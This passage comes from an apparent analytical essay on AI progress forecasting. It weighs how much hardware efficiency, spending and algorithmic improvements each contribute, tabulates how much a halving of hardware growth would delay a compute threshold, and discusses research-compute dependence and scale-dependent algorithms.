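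The companies' own statements favour the higher figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point on the same day, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). If outsiders overestimate training compute more for recent models than for older ones, studies that rely on such estimates attribute to compute some progress that came from algorithms.

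OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast of hardware prices, helped analyse the data for the evaluation group METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

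Better chips cannot explain a sevenfold change of pace within a few months, since nothing comparable happened to speed per dollar. New algorithms or a sudden increase in the size of training runs could explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If this is right, part of the jump came from chips the company had already bought, and hardware can contribute to progress well after it arrives. The measure also misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on it, and Epoch AI lists heavier use of it among the changes that accompanied the 2024 acceleration.

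### How long slower hardware would delay a threshold

Let h, s and a be the yearly logarithmic growth of hardware efficiency, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and g their sum. A model that needs D times today's effective compute is ln D/g years away. If the growth of hardware efficiency halves, the wait lengthens by a fraction

h/(2g − h).

The table applies this to a threshold of 1,000 times today's effective compute. Hardware improves by 30% a year at first, and by 14% when its growth halves (two years at 14% equal one year at 30%). Spending growth of 1.5-fold a year and the flat case are assumptions, included because no company can quadruple its budget every year for long.

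| Spending, per year | Algorithms, per year | Months to threshold | Delay if hardware growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 6× | 24 | 0.9 months |
| 4.1× | 1.9× | 36 | 2.2 months |
| 1.5× | 6× | 34 | 1.9 months |
| 1.5× | 1.9× | 63 | 7 months |
| Flat | 6× | 40 | 2.8 months |
| Flat | 1.9× | 92 | 16 months |

At the rates in the first row, hardware accounts for 8% of the growth in effective compute, and halving the pace of hardware progress delays the threshold by less than a month. In the last row, hardware accounts for 29%, and the same slowdown delays the threshold by more than a year. Hardware forecasts therefore matter most in scenarios where AI is already slow to arrive.

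For companies short of electricity rather than money, hardware is already improving at the slower rate. Between the A100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed per watt rose 2.2-fold over six years, which is also 14% a year.

We can check this without the disputed rate for algorithms by using Ho and colleagues' scale, on which ability at the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year. Hardware growth of 30% a year contributes 0.168 × 0.26 = 0.044 units, again 8% of the total. If hardware growth halved, a level of ability that was five years away would take about 2.5 months longer to reach (1.8 to 3 months across the three LLaMA families). The uncertainty in the trend itself is much larger. Given the 95% interval for the yearly rise, 0.45 to 0.67 units, the same level could be anywhere from 4.1 to 6.1 years away.

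Even the wide statistical margin for chips moves the date only moderately. If price-performance in five years turned out 3.6 times lower than the central forecast, the other factors would have to make up the shortfall. This would take a little over four months at the rates in the first row of the table, where effective compute grows 32-fold a year, and 17 months at the rates in the last row.

### Computing power also drives research

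These calculations hold algorithmic progress fixed while hardware slows down. A good objection is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

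software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Tadepalli applies it to METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy them more computing power. Counting that purchase separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

The same exponent can be used to estimate roughly how much the objection matters. Suppose the growth rate of research compute falls by the same amount as that of hardware. If hardware growth halves, research compute after five years is e^(−0.13 × 5) = 0.52 of what it would have been, and algorithms improve at 0.52^0.45 = 0.74 of their former rate. At the rates in the first row of the table, a threshold that was five years away moves back by about eight months, instead of 2.4 months from the direct effect of hardware alone. A stall as severe as the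 one in clock speeds would delay it by about 15 months instead of four. The indirect delay grows with the horizon because the shortfall in experiments accumulates.

The exponent of 0.45 is a modelling choice rather than a measurement, and companies could protect their experiments by spending more or serving fewer customers. On the other hand, the calculation ignores that slower progress would give them weaker AI systems to help with the research.

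Algorithms may depend on computing power in a second way, which Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some methods may help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match what its 2025 algorithms would have achieved with 10²⁶, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. At the 2025 training scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms match what the old ones would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The extra gain depends on the larger training run, and would shrink if computing power grew more slowly. Davidson expects the effect to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the scale of training has changed much.

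Davidson's larger question is whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips. In the models he describes, this depends on whether each improvement in algorithms makes the next one come faster, despite diminishing returns. If it does, even a complete halt in hardware progress would delay a threshold only briefly once AI had taken over the research. If it does not, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow, and forecasts of price-performance would matter more than the first rows of the table imply.
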